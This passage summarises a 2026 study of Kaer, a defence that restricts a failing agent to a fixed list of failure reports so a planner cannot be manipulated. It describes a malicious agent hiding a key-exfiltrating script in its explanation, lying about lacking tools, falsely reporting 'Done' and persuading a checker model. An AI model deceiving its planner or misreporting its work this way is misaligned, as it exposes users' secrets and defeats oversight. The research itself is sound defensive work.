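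In *Kaer*, Mallick, Rose and colleagues (2026) limit this influence by restricting what an agent can say when a task goes wrong. In many systems, an agent that can't finish its part explains why, and a planner reads the explanation and changes the plan. A malicious agent can hide instructions in its explanation. In one example, an agent tells the planner that it must run a script to continue, and the script sends secret keys to an outside address.

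In Kaer, the agent chooses from a fixed list of failures instead, such as "input artifact absent" or "directive underspecified". Mallick and colleagues based the list largely on MAST. The planner receives the chosen failure with standard suggestions for repair, but none of the agent's own words. It can then change the plan in seven ways, such as by repeating a step, adding a step or giving one to another agent. Ordinary code rejects any new plan that would give an agent tools or information that the policies don't allow.

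The researchers tested Kaer on 14 tasks that required a change of plan. In the attack trials, the agent that reads files was malicious and pursued one of 14 aims, such as deleting data or ending the task early. They ran 820 attacks and 70 trials without an attacker on each system. The table shows the percentage of attacks that failed and, after the slash, the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attacker.

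| System | gpt-5.6-sol | gpt-5.6-terra | deepseek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaer | 92.3 / 64.3 | 88.0 / 65.7 | 79.9 / 41.4 |
| Kaer with free-text explanations | 75.7 / 74.3 | 76.3 / 60.0 | 72.3 / 51.4 |
| ControlValve, which fixes its rules in advance | 69.8 / 54.3 | 80.4 / 34.3 | 78.7 / 54.3 |
| Magentic-One, with no defence | 35.0 / 91.4 | 47.8 / 78.6 | 50.1 / 84.3 |

The first two rows differ only in how agents report failures. With gpt-5.6-sol, the fixed list cut the number of successful attacks from 199 to 63, but the team also completed seven fewer of the 70 tasks. An honest agent sometimes needs to tell the planner something the list can't express, such as which website has the missing data.

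A fixed list also can't stop an agent from lying. An agent can falsely report that it lacks the tools for a job, so that the planner gives the job to another agent. Attackers who tried to redirect work this way succeeded in 23% of trials with gpt-5.6-sol.

The planner doesn't read the output of tasks that agents report as successful, so an attacker can do nothing and report "Done". This worked in 34% of trials with gpt-5.6-sol. It never worked against Magentic-One on the same model, because Magentic-One's orchestrator reads every reply. Not reading an agent's output protects the planner from manipulation but also hides signs that the agent hasn't done the work. A malicious agent can also put instructions in its output, which the next agent reads and may follow.

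Mallick and colleagues added a language model that checks the output of each task reported as successful. Against attackers who always reported success, this raised the share of failed attacks from about 87% to 96.8% on both GPT models. But the checker has to read the attacker's text, so the attacker can try to persuade the checker instead.
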